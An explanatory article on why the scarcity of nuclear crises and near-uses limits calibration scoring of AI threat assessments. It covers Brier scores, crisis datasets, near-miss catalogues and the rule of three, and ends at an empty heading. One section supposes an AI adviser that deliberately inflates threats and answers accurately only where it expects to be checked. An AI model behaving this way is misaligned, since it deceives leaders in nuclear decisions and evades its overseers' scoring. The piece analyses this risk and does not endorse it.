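# Why rare nuclear crises limit calibration scoring of AI threat assessments

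## What does it take to score an adviser's warnings?

Strategic warning is the part of intelligence work that tells political leaders of a coming danger, such as an invasion, a coup or a missile launch, early enough for them to respond. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, give as examples Chinese troops moving in the Taiwan Strait and a North Korean nuclear launch towards Seoul. On their account, a good warning mostly gives leaders time to deter, negotiate or prepare.

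An *AI adviser* is an AI system that gives leaders or analysts threat assessments but has no authority to act on them. It gathers reports (satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted messages, news), assesses the other side's intentions, and gives a probability of attack. If it tended to overstate danger, leaders who trusted it might put their forces on alert or even strike first, so anyone who relies on it needs a way to check its warnings. The usual way is to record its probabilities and compare them with what happened. Nuclear crises are so rare that there may be very few cases to compare.

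### What AI does in strategic warning in 2026

AI is better at gathering warning data than at judging it. Austin Long, a nuclear policy scholar at MIT, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that computers already process most of the infrared and radar data behind American missile warning, and that machine learning helps with the first sorting of satellite images. People still interpret the results. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, says the difficulty is judging intent. Software may be good at spotting a launch, but it may lack the political and military context needed to decide whether the launch is a real threat.

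The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* solicitation, which closed in September 2026, asked companies for tools that fuse live video, radar and classified reports into "confidence-scored alerts" and show results within five seconds of the data arriving. Because this was a call for bids, it is evidence that the Pentagon wants such tools, but not that it has them. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp write in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses are a lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

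The use of AI has gone further in written intelligence. CIA deputy director Michael Ellis disclosed in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no person took part in writing it. Ellis also said that AI "coworkers" will draft key judgments and flag trends, while analysts continue to do the thinking. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* reports that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement, and that agencies have not yet decided how much confidence to place in them.

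Conflict-forecasting models come closest to an adviser that states probabilities. For The Economist's *AI models are being used to predict conflict*, the think-tank RAND ran its new forecasting system on Iran. The system gave a 20% chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026, without classified intelligence or the human vetting that government customers usually get. UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use another model, CAST, which predicts political violence up to six months ahead. The UN Development Programme and the EU's diplomatic service use VIEWS, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the UN Development Programme, told The Economist that his team finds such models useful only once fighting is under way. He considers all of them unreliable for predicting new conflicts.

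The other uses are only proposals. Balakrishnan and colleagues want Britain and the United States to build, in three phases, a simulation that would run thousands of versions of a developing crisis. Until then, they want analysts to treat model outputs as data points, not as finished intelligence. Long imagines a series of small steps from the binder of nuclear options that an American president has today, to the same binder on a tablet, to an interactive adviser that recommends courses of action. He thinks each step might be reasonable but would require considerable caution. It is hard to know whether any government has gone further in private because intelligence agencies use AI almost entirely in secret, as Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* points out.

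### Scoring a probability

A *probability forecast* attaches a number to an event, like RAND's 20% for Iran. Neither outcome can refute it, because events with a 20% chance happen about one time in five. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) starts from the same puzzle of whether a forecaster who gives a 25% chance of rain was wrong if it rains. Only a long run of days can settle this, and each day needs a known outcome to score the forecast against. That known outcome is the *ground truth*, which for rain is the rain gauge reading.

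(A warning in words, such as "attack is a serious possibility", has to become a number before anyone can score it this way. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, would add forecasting to analysts' existing methods, in part to improve how they express uncertainty.)

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the events to which a forecaster gives 10%, about one in ten happens. Suppose a forecaster says 30% on each of 100 days. If it rains on 30 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated. If it rains on 10, the forecaster has promised three times as much rain as fell, and bad luck is a poor excuse. Were the chance really 30% each day, independently, ten or fewer wet days would turn up less than twice in a million such runs. (Real wet days come in spells, which makes the figure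 less extreme.)

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it rained, 0 if it did not) over all the forecasts. A lower score is better. The forecaster scores (30 × 0.7² + 70 × 0.3²) / 100 = 0.21 if 30 days are wet, and the same forecasts score 0.13 if 10 days are wet.

So the exaggerator gets the *better* score. That looks like a mistake, but it only reflects the climate: rain is easier to forecast where it seldom falls. The fair comparison is with someone who said 10% every day in the same dry place, and who would have scored 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the gap between the 30% stated and the 10% that happened, and it is the part of the Brier score that measures calibration. Foster and Vohra write it, in slightly different notation, as

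$$C=\sum_p \frac{n_p}{t}\,(\rho_p-p)^2$$

where $t$ is the number of forecasts, $n_p$ is how many of them stated the probability $p$, and $\rho_p$ is the share of those on which it rained. A raw Brier score therefore means little by itself. Where the event is rare, nearly everyone who states low probabilities scores well, including people who know nothing.

The Brier score is also a *proper scoring rule*, which is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports what it believes. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is $p$ and announces $q$, its expected score is $p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$, which rearranges to $p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$. The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero only when $q=p$. Announcing 30% while believing 10% worsens the expected score by 0.04 per forecast. A smaller exaggeration, such as announcing 12%, worsens it by only 0.0004, a hundredth as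 much. The penalty applies only if somebody eventually learns the outcome and calculates the score.

The method also works on political forecasts if there are enough of them. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, spent two decades collecting experts' predictions. Foster and Vohra quote his results for ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Pessimists gave a 70% probability to bleak scenarios that happened 12% of the time. Optimists did almost as badly, giving 65% to favourable scenarios that happened 15% of the time.

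### Telling dangerous cases from safe ones

Where it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The forecaster is only repeating the *base rate*, which is how often the event has happened in comparable cases, and anyone can look that up. The forecaster lacks *discrimination*, the ability to tell dangerous cases from safe ones. Tetlock calls a closely related property "resolution", and the Harvard Kennedy School reports that he named it and calibration as the two things good forecasting rests on.

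A second forecaster says 40% on 20 of the days, 8 of which turn out wet, and 2.5% on the other 80, 2 of which turn out wet. This forecaster is also calibrated, and is far more useful than the base-rate forecaster.

| Forecasts over 100 days | Wet days | Brier score | Part due to miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 30% every day | 10 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 10% every day | 10 | 0.09 | 0 |
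| 40% on 20 days, 2.5% on 80 days | 10 | 0.0675 | 0 |

A forecaster can also discriminate between cases without being calibrated. Foster and Vohra give an example in which it rains every other day, and a forecaster says 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet one. These forecasts are slightly off, since the true frequencies are zero and one, but they carry much more information than a calibrated forecast of 50% every day. Similarly, an adviser that says 30% when the danger is 10%, and 60% when it is 20%, overstates the danger both times but ranks the cases correctly, and a reader who knew about the overstatement could correct for it.

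A forecaster can be calibrated without understanding what it forecasts. Foster and Vohra prove that a forecaster who knows no meteorology can become calibrated in the long run, on any sequence of wet and dry days, by randomising its forecasts in light of past outcomes. The proof treats forecasting as a game against Nature. If Nature had to announce its strategy in advance, the forecaster could work out each day's chance of rain, round it to the nearest permitted value and be nearly calibrated. The minimax theorem then guarantees a randomised strategy that does as well without the announcement.

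Splitting the record into parts, such as days that follow two dry ones, and requiring calibration within each part makes the test harder for crude forecasters to pass. But the economist Alvaro Sandroni showed that if a test ends after a finite number of days, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can reliably pass it, then some ignorant forecaster can reliably pass it too. Calibration therefore doesn't prove expertise. This matters less when checking for exaggeration, because a calibrated forecaster cannot overstate the danger on average.

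### What a record needs

Rain is a convenient example because it supplies many cases, with a new forecast every day that can be checked by the next. Foster and Vohra remark that the definition of calibration is meaningless when no forecast is ever repeated. Political models that predict where an event will take place forecast days or weeks ahead, according to Balakrishnan and colleagues, but those that score a country's instability forecast years ahead, so each score takes years to check.

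The cases also have to be comparable, because calculating a frequency means pooling them. Rainy days are much alike, and Balakrishnan and colleagues note that even a cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms, which meteorologists know a great deal about. Coups and wars have less in common, so an adviser's accuracy on one kind of crisis may be a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

Scoring a warning also requires someone to establish what happened. CAST correctly predicted that the Brazilian state of Ceará would see two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings in July 2023. People could check this because ACLED, the non-profit behind the model, pays some 150 researchers to track such events. It is easier to disagree about whether a regime has "collapsed".

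Last, the forecast must not alter the outcome. Predicting the weather doesn't change it, but Scognamillo warns that predictions of unrest, right or wrong, will tempt some governments to crack down in advance. If no unrest follows, the forecaster may have been wrong, or may have been right and prompted the crackdown that prevented it.

All four requirements are hard to meet for nuclear warnings. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) describes nuclear crises as rare and dependent on the history and strategic culture of the states involved, so each is a doubtful guide to the next. Accounts differ on how close past incidents came to nuclear use, and leaders will probably act on a warning they believe.

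### Honest error and deliberate exaggeration

*Threat inflation* means stating a danger as greater than the evidence supports, whether by mistake or on purpose. It is different from caution. A leader may sensibly prepare for an attack with only a 5% chance of happening, because being caught unprepared would be a catastrophe, but the adviser should still say 5%. If the adviser says 40% to make sure the leader prepares, it takes over the leader's decision.

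An honest adviser can overestimate threats. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, report on a workshop whose participants identified seven biases that matter in nuclear crises. One was worst-case thinking, the tendency to assume the worst when the signals are incomplete. They write that it may be justified in ordinary risk management, but that in a nuclear crisis it can lead to irreversible action against a threat that exists only in someone's perception. They add that AI systems have their own biases, which come from training data and from what their designers chose to optimise. An AI adviser trained on worried analysts' reports could well learn to assume the worst too.

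A deliberate exaggerator believes the probability is 10% but says 30%, while an honest adviser that errs high believes 30% and says so. "Believes" here is shorthand for the probability that the system's own processing of the evidence supports. Over the 100 days of rain forecasts, both advisers say 30% and it rains 10% of the time, so no scoring rule applied to those records can tell them apart. The remedies differ, because an honest adviser is not working against its users or developers. Users can discount its error once they know the size, and developers can train the error away. A deliberate exaggerator can respond to scoring by answering accurately wherever it expects a check and overstating only on questions that no outcome is likely to settle.

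## How many nuclear crises and near-uses are there to score against?

The only wartime uses of nuclear weapons were the United States' bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) points out that these two bombings are the only direct evidence about wartime use. Japan had no nuclear weapons, so no nuclear-armed state has ever used them against another.

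Anyone who wants to score a nuclear warning therefore has to look for other cases. Nuclear crises are the occasions when leaders would have wanted an adviser to give them a probability. Near-uses are incidents in which, by some accounts, somebody came close to using a nuclear weapon, and they could perhaps substitute for the nuclear use that never happened. Scholars have counted both, and their totals range from 12 to 60, mainly because they count different things.

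### Nuclear crises

The International Crisis Behavior project, an academic project whose data conflict scholars widely use, lists 512 crises of all kinds between 1918 and 2021. It defines a crisis as a situation in which, after a disruptive act or event, hostile behaviour between two states changes in type or intensifies, destabilising their relationship and making military hostilities more likely. A crisis is nuclear if both states have nuclear weapons, even if neither threatens or considers using them.

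Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, used the project's data to test whether the side with more nuclear weapons tends to get its way, and reported that it does. His evidence was 52 "nuclear crisis dyads" (a dyad is a pair of states), but they come from only 20 crises, from the Korean War to the standoff that followed the attack on India's parliament in December 2001.

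Some of the growth from 20 to 52 comes from crises with more than two nuclear-armed parties. The Berlin Wall crisis of 1961 set the Soviet Union against the United States, Britain and France, which makes three pairs. Splitting the crises this way gives 26 pairs. Kroenig then entered each pair twice, once from each side, so the Cuban missile crisis appears once as an American victory and once as a Soviet defeat. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, compare this to a pollster who records each voter in an exit poll twice, once as voting for one candidate and once as voting against the other, and then claims to have doubled the sample.

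Kroenig tried to allow for the overlap by marking which rows belonged together in his statistical model. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, found that the variable he used for this was faulty and identified 17 groups instead of 26. Correcting it increased the standard error by about 43%. The p-value, the probability of seeing a result at least this strong if superiority made no difference, rose from 0.003 to 0.04. A further correction for the small number of groups raised it to 0.07, above Kroenig's threshold of 0.05.

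That was before they questioned any of the history. Higgins and colleagues would drop three of the 26 pairs:

- France in 1961, because it had no usable arsenal until 1964.
- Israel in the Six Day War of 1967, because CIA reports suggest that it built its first weapons later that year.
- The Congo crisis of 1964, because the United States only helped Belgian forces with a hostage rescue and never confronted the Soviet Union.

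They would also change the recorded winner of some of the others. For example, Kroenig coded the 1969 fighting between China and the Soviet Union on the Ussuri River as a Soviet victory, although most historians call it a stalemate and Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island.

To see how much these judgments matter, Higgins and colleagues asked how far someone would have to believe their revisions before Kroenig's result went away. For each level of belief they generated 200 versions of the data, adopting each revision with that probability, and combined the estimates. The answer was about 5%, even with a more lenient threshold of 0.10. A reader who gives each revision one chance in twenty of being right can no longer conclude that superiority helps. If the reader accepts all of Kroenig's figures for the Indian and Pakistani arsenals, the level rises to about 20%, which is still low.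 (Theirs is a draft, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions of any kind from so few cases.)

Kroenig's question was easier to study than nuclear use because crises regularly end with one side ahead, which gave him victories to compare with defeats. Someone scoring forecasts of nuclear use starts with 20 crises, all of which ended without it. Counting each crisis from both sides doesn't help, because a forecast of nuclear use over Cuba has the same outcome whether it goes to Washington or Moscow. Splitting crises into pairs of opposing states helps very little, since the three pairs in the Berlin crisis would almost certainly have gone to war together.

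Four crises since then also seem to fit the definition. Indian and Chinese troops faced each other at Doklam, near the border with Bhutan, in 2017, and fought in the Galwan valley in 2020. India and Pakistan bombed each other's territory in 2019 and fought again in May 2025. The project's data stop in 2021, so they do not yet include the 2025 fighting. Counting all four, there have been about two dozen nuclear crises in some 75 years, few enough that a modest exaggeration in a threat assessment could go unnoticed.

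Other recent confrontations are harder to classify. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia's invasion counts as a nuclear crisis only if the United States or its allies are considered a party to the conflict. Counting threats instead of crises is not much clearer. Media reports suggested that Russian leaders made 135 nuclear threats between February 2022 and the end of 2024. Perkovich (2026) finds that most were frightening allusions or symbolic gestures with no change in the readiness of nuclear forces, though he makes an exception for the autumn of 2022.

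People may agree that a crisis occurred but disagree about whether it was meaningfully nuclear. After the India-Pakistan ceasefire of May 2025, President Trump said that "we stopped a nuclear conflict". The Nautilus Institute's *How to assess nuclear threats in the twenty first century* contrasts this with studies by Indian and Pakistani analysts, who concluded that neither side made a nuclear threat or thought the other had made one. An AI adviser that had warned of a serious nuclear danger that month would seem accurate if scored against Trump's account, but alarmist if scored against these studies.

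### Near-uses

Even if no crisis has ended in nuclear use, some may have come close enough to count. In *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the London think-tank Chatham House, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) describe 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. They looked for incidents in which someone contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgment or misperception. They excluded accidents with the weapons themselves. They also excluded the Berlin crisis of 1961, judging that both sides were hedging deliberately and had not misread each other, and the siege of Dien Bien Phu in 1954, when the United States may have considered giving nuclear weapons to the French. Chatham House's later *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016) has one case fewer.

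Bennett's *Historical Case Study* includes both Berlin and Dien Bien Phu. It lists 12 episodes in which leaders contemplated using nuclear weapons and, separately, 13 close calls of accidental or unauthorised use. Bennett defines "contemplated" broadly because he would rather include cases that later prove irrelevant than miss ones that matter. A leader who puts nuclear forces on higher alert in a crisis qualifies, even if only to make them harder to destroy.

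*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) has the longest list, with 60 incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war. They include the Second World War (which did become a nuclear war), the 2018 false missile alert in Hawaii, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. Baum and colleagues do not rate how close any incident came to nuclear war. They say that estimating the probability of nuclear war would require such ratings, but that closeness depends on subtle historical interpretation, on which experts disagree.

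As an example of that disagreement, they contrast the Chatham House report with *“On the brink”—really?* (2017) by the French strategist Bruno Tertrais. Tertrais reviewed 12 technical incidents and 25 alleged nuclear crises, and placed all 37 between "not-so-close" and "very distant".

| Catalogue | What qualifies | Number | How close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | Near-use through misjudgment or misperception | 13 | Close; the world was lucky |
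| Bennett | Leaders contemplated use, or there was an accidental or unauthorised close call | 12 + 13 | Varies by case |
| Baum and colleagues | Anything that might have threatened to become nuclear war | 60 | Not rated |
| Tertrais | Alleged crises and technical incidents | 37 | "Not-so-close" to "very distant" |

The dispute is partly about how to interpret human restraint. Lewis and colleagues stress that individuals prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying protocol, and they call this luck because the next officer might obey. Tertrais looks at a similar history and finds that people were, with rare exceptions, responsible and careful. More documents might not settle this, since both views fit the same events.

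Some of it is about procedure, though, and there the evidence can help. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. The usual account is that he prevented a nuclear war. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, if Petrov had passed the alarm on as real, the General Staff would have validated it and called the political leaders. They could then have issued a preliminary command, which would only have enabled the channels that could carry a launch order. The General Staff would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before asking for that order, and because the alarm was false, there would have been no explosions.

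This makes the incident look much less close to nuclear use, but not harmless. Podvig still puts false alarms among the most dangerous kinds of incident, and he notes that the system technically allowed leaders to launch on warning alone. How close the 1983 incident came depends on how likely frightened leaders were to depart from the procedure, which nobody can look up.

The catalogues also overlap with the list of crises. Eight of the 13 cases in the Chatham House report took place during or just after crises that Kroenig counted, and four of those eight come from the Cuban missile crisis and its aftermath. Adding the 13 near-uses to the 20 crises would therefore give far fewer than 33 separate tests of an adviser.

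### The submarine B-59

Disagreement over how close a crisis came to nuclear use affects how it is scored, as one of the best-known incidents of the Cuban crisis shows. In October 1962 American ships found a Soviet submarine, B-59, and dropped depth charges to force it to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Podvig writes that naval crews had custody of such weapons once at sea, and that Soviet nuclear weapons did not yet have locks to prevent unauthorised use. Whether the submarine came close to firing therefore depends on what a few officers said and meant.

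Baum and colleagues describe two accounts. In the first, published by the Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi in 2002, the submarine's commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, may have narrowly prevented the launch by refusing to agree. In the second, published by the historian Svetlana Savranskaya in 2007, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky down, but Savitsky never decided to fire and the submarine never came close to firing.

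Suppose that, at the start of that week, one adviser had given an 80% probability that a Soviet submarine would come close to firing a nuclear weapon, and another had given 10%. If Mozgovoi is right, the event happened, and their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.81. If Savranskaya is right, it did not happen, and the scores are 0.64 and 0.01. Which adviser did much better therefore depends on which account is right. Mozgovoi's account took 40 years to appear and Savranskaya's another five, so a scorekeeper might have had to change the result long after people had stopped using either adviser.

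Both accounts agree that nobody fired the torpedo. Scoring becomes ambiguous only when the scorekeeper asks whether someone nearly used a nuclear weapon instead of whether someone used one. The answer to whether one was used is clear and always no, while answers about near-use vary more but are less certain.

### Why the cases do not add up

Even an agreed list of crises would mix very different situations. Political scientists use four models of nuclear crisis, which differ in whether either side has a reason to use nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control how far the fighting escalates. A side might have a reason to go first if, for instance, its arsenal is small enough that it fears losing it. Leaders' ability to control escalation depends on things like their control over their own forces and how well they can communicate with the other side.

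| Model | Reason to go first? | Can leaders control it? | Risk of nuclear use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Weak | Yes | Lowest | India and China at Doklam, 2017 |
| Staircase | Strong | Yes | Moderate, from a deliberate decision | India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | Weak | No | Moderate, from loss of control | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 |
| Firestorm | Strong | No | Highest | A possible US–North Korean crisis |

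India and China deployed hundreds of troops at Doklam, but neither side had much fear that anyone would use nuclear weapons. Both had long-standing policies against using them first, and they kept talking throughout.

In the Kargil war, Pakistan had the weaker army and threatened to use nuclear weapons first to make up for it. Its warnings made it fairly clear that the danger lay in Indian forces crossing the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. India kept its aircraft and troops on its own side, even though this meant heavier casualties. An adviser in Delhi would have needed to judge what Pakistan's leaders would decide to do if India crossed the line.

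During the Cuban missile crisis, neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had much to gain from striking first. The danger was that someone lower in the chain of command would start a war. One instance involved the Soviet submarine B-59. In another, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear-tipped missiles that their pilots could have fired on their own authority. An AI adviser excellent at reading Khrushchev's intentions might have missed both incidents.

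These classifications are debatable, because two features are probably not enough to describe a crisis and leaders can misjudge both at the time. But the examples do differ, which limits what an average can show. As a hypothetical example, if 15 of 20 crises were like Doklam, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of nuclear use, and five were like Cuba, each with a 1 in 20 chance, the average would be about 1.3%. An adviser that said 1.3% every time would be well calibrated over the whole set, but it would overstate the danger thirteenfold in the mild crises and understate it almost fourfold in the severe ones.

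Mild crises probably also outnumber the other kinds in any dataset, because leaders enter a crisis more readily if they think it is unlikely to turn nuclear. Firestorm crises should be the rarest, and the example in the table is hypothetical. An adviser's record could therefore consist mostly of the cases that matter least and include none of the kind in which leaders would most need to trust the adviser.

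Longer lists make this problem worse. Baum and colleagues sort the ways a nuclear war could start into 14 scenarios, including deliberate first strikes, several types of false alarm and escalation from a conventional war. Sixty incidents spread over 14 scenarios average about four each. Pooling the incidents gives a larger sample, but it isn't clear what a score on that sample would measure, because skill at dismissing false radar alarms is not evidence of skill at predicting whether a losing army will use a nuclear weapon.

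### Missing cases

All these counts include only publicly known incidents. Bennett writes that governments have very strong incentives to hide nuclear close calls and anything that would reveal how their warning and launch procedures work. Some incidents may be unknown even to the people who nearly caused them. He therefore treats the public list as a lower bound. Lewis and colleagues suspect that states classify such records partly to avoid embarrassment, and say that their 13 cases may be all there are or only a small fraction.

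Secrecy also affects which countries appear on the lists. American leaders figure in 11 of Bennett's 12 episodes of contemplated use; the exception is the Soviet Union's quarrel with China in 1969. That may reflect American archives as much as American behaviour. Lewis and colleagues warn that Britain and the United States can look more accident-prone than others simply because they have released more information. The Soviet Union or Russia appears in six of the cases on their list and the United States in four. China and North Korea appear in none, which Lewis and colleagues treat as a gap in knowledge rather than a sign of safety.

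Podvig is more confident about the Soviet Union. He thinks it fairly likely that the most serious incidents there have become public, although he writes that documents on Soviet accidents are practically non-existent and that most of what historians know comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. His view is reasonable for a state that collapsed more than 30 years ago and whose officers have since talked to historians. There is little reason to expect the same of China, North Korea or Pakistan, where nothing comparable has happened.

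The National Academies committee that studied how to analyse the risk of nuclear war is cautious about using near misses. It accepts that they can point to weaknesses that still exist, but says that the evidence may be incomplete, that people can interpret the same episode in many ways, and that analysts should treat past near misses as statistical data only after checking that they still apply. As an example of a thin record, the committee uses terrorism. A University of Maryland database lists 13 attacks with radiological weapons, and one man carried out 10 of them by posting envelopes of radioactive minerals to Japanese government offices over three days.

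It is hard to show that old cases still apply, because governments make changes after near misses. During the Cuban crisis, official messages between Washington and Moscow took about six hours to arrive, and in 1963 the two governments set up a hotline. The National Academies committee notes that such repairs may have removed the cause of a past failure, while other flaws may remain unnoticed. The same crisis would unfold differently today, so an adviser's score on it would partly reflect how well the adviser judged a system that no longer exists.

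## How long would the record take to expose an exaggerating adviser?

An adviser that states a yearly risk of nuclear use also implies how long the world should expect to go without one. If it says 10% every year, the chance of getting through one year without nuclear use is 90%, through two years 81%, and through ten years 35%. In general, a stated yearly risk $q$ gives $n$ quiet years a probability of

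$$(1-q)^n$$

When that probability gets very small, either something unlikely has happened or the adviser's figure was too high. The cutoff is a convention, usually 5%, which is what Kroenig used. With that cutoff, a correct figure would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of being rejected.

### Counting quiet years

The table applies this test to three stated risks. It is only an illustration, because it assumes that the true risk is 1% and that every year is equally dangerous.

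| Stated yearly risk | Quiet years needed to reject it | Chance of that many quiet years if the true risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 75% |
| 5% | 59 | 55% |
| 2% | 149 | 22% |

The last column is the test's *power*, the probability that it exposes an adviser that is exaggerating. The test will probably expose a tenfold exaggeration within a career. Refuting an adviser that only doubles the risk takes 149 years without nuclear use, and there is a 78% chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon before then, which would make the adviser look right.

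The scorekeeper could keep testing the adviser after a nuclear use by including that use in the count. A record of 46 years with no more than one use would be enough to reject an estimate of 10% a year, and if the true risk were 1%, this test would expose the exaggeration 92% of the time. For an adviser that puts the risk at 2%, a test with an 80% chance of exposing the exaggeration would need more than 900 years of records, with about nine nuclear uses expected in that time.

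In reality, some years are more dangerous than others. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the cryptographer Martin Hellman considers the first 66 years of nuclear deterrence, which he dates from 1955. He thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably contained more than 10% of the risk in that period, although it was only 0.13% of the time. The National Academies add that frequency-based risk methods are harder to apply because adversaries are intelligent and adapt.

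A good adviser would therefore change its figure from year to year. The test still works, because the scorekeeper can multiply together the chances of no nuclear use that the adviser gave for each year. But an adviser that puts the risk at 0.1% in each calm year gives 50 such years a 95% chance of passing without nuclear use, so nearly all the evidence about whether it exaggerates has to come from crises.

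### Counting crises

Suppose the adviser instead states a risk of nuclear use for each crisis. All 20 crises in Kroenig's data ended without nuclear use. If the adviser had said 20% each time, it would have given that result a probability of $0.8^{20}$, or 1.2%, and the scorekeeper could reject its figure. If it had said 10%, the probability would have been 12%, too high for the scorekeeper to reject the figure. Adding the four more recent crises lowers that probability only to 8%.

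Rejecting an estimate of 10% risk per crisis takes 29 crises without nuclear use. The first 20 nuclear crises came in the 56 years from 1945 to 2001, about one every 2.8 years. At that rate, 29 crises would take about 81 years. If the true risk were 5% per crisis, the chance of all 29 passing without nuclear use would be only 23%.

These figures are for an adviser that has been giving warnings since 1945. An AI adviser that a government adopts today has no such record. Asking it how dangerous the Berlin crisis was would prove little, because it knows how the crisis ended. Its 81-year record would start with its first warning. Developers would replace the model many times during that period, and it isn't clear that a successor should inherit its score.

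Seismologists have a similar problem with large earthquakes. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking, before any observations arrive, whether the expected amount of data could distinguish two forecasts. In one of its simulations, an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance in each of 2,000 to 20,000 bins. Even the smallest version has 2,000 cases and about two events, whereas the Cuban missile crisis can't be divided into 2,000 separate tests.

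### The rule of three

The same calculation also works in reverse. Instead of asking how many quiet years it takes to reject a given figure, one can ask which figures the quiet years so far already reject. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside*, do this for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. They set $(1-p)^n$ equal to the chosen error rate $\alpha$ and solve for $p$, which gives an upper limit of

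$$p_u = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

With $\alpha$ at 5%, this is very close to $3/n$ when $n$ is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. If an event has not happened in $n$ independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability is at most $3/n$.

By December 2026 the world had gone 81 years without nuclear use in war, so the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit on the yearly risk of 3/81, or 3.7% (3.6% by the exact formula). For the 20 crises, the exact formula gives a limit of 14% per crisis. The record is therefore evidence against an adviser that puts the average yearly risk since 1945 at 5%, but not against one that puts it at 3%.

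The 3.7% is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the record is compatible with every lower figure, including zero. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from a small trial that a treatment is harmless, but people can also make the opposite mistake of treating the limit as the actual risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how regulators have drug companies use the rule to classify side effects that doctors report only after a drug goes on sale, and notes that this can make some side effects look more common than they are. An adviser that gave 3.7% as the yearly risk of nuclear war, just to be safe, would be exaggerating the threat in the same way.

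Assuming the worst about a test's false-positive rate might not be safe. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes how Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. She was the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the test's false-positive rate was at most 0.023%, and using that upper limit gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. The paper's best estimate of the false-positive rate was lower, which raised her chance to 5.3%, almost three times as high. Someone who assumed the worst about a missile-warning system's false alarms would likewise be too quick to dismiss a warning of a real attack.

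Hellman estimates the yearly risk at about 1%, with a range from a third of a percent to 3%. He compares the years of deterrence to coin tosses that have all come up tails, and says that one should also look at whether the coin teetered on its edge before it fell, as it did in 1962. This is a reasonable way to get more out of the record, but the quiet years themselves contribute little to the estimate. The probability of so many quiet years would be about 0.1% if the yearly risk were 10%, 52% if it were 1% and 94% if it were 0.1%. They are therefore strong evidence against 10%, which Hellman takes as his upper bound, but barely help to distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

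Hellman argues against a risk as low as 0.1% a year because it would mean current policies could run for about a thousand years before a nuclear war would be expected. At the past rate, that period would include some 15 crises like the Cuban one, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war. His argument depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was, and the people who lived through it disagreed. He reports that Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100.

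Researchers who study large wars have more cases but still cannot settle a similar question. They disagree about whether the "long peace", the period since 1945 without a great-power war on the scale of the world wars, shows that the world has become safer. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the average wait between conflicts with at least 10 million casualties at 136 years, and concludes that 70 years of peace reveal little about the chance of another world war. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Aaron Clauset simulated future wars assuming that nothing had changed. He found that the postwar pattern, with a large war every 12.8 years on average, would have to last about another century before chance became a poor explanation.

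However, *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) points to other work that does find a decline over time. A decline would shorten the record usable for scoring an adviser, because the quiet years of the 1950s would be evidence about a different risk from the one the adviser is assessing now.

### Why the Brier score does not help

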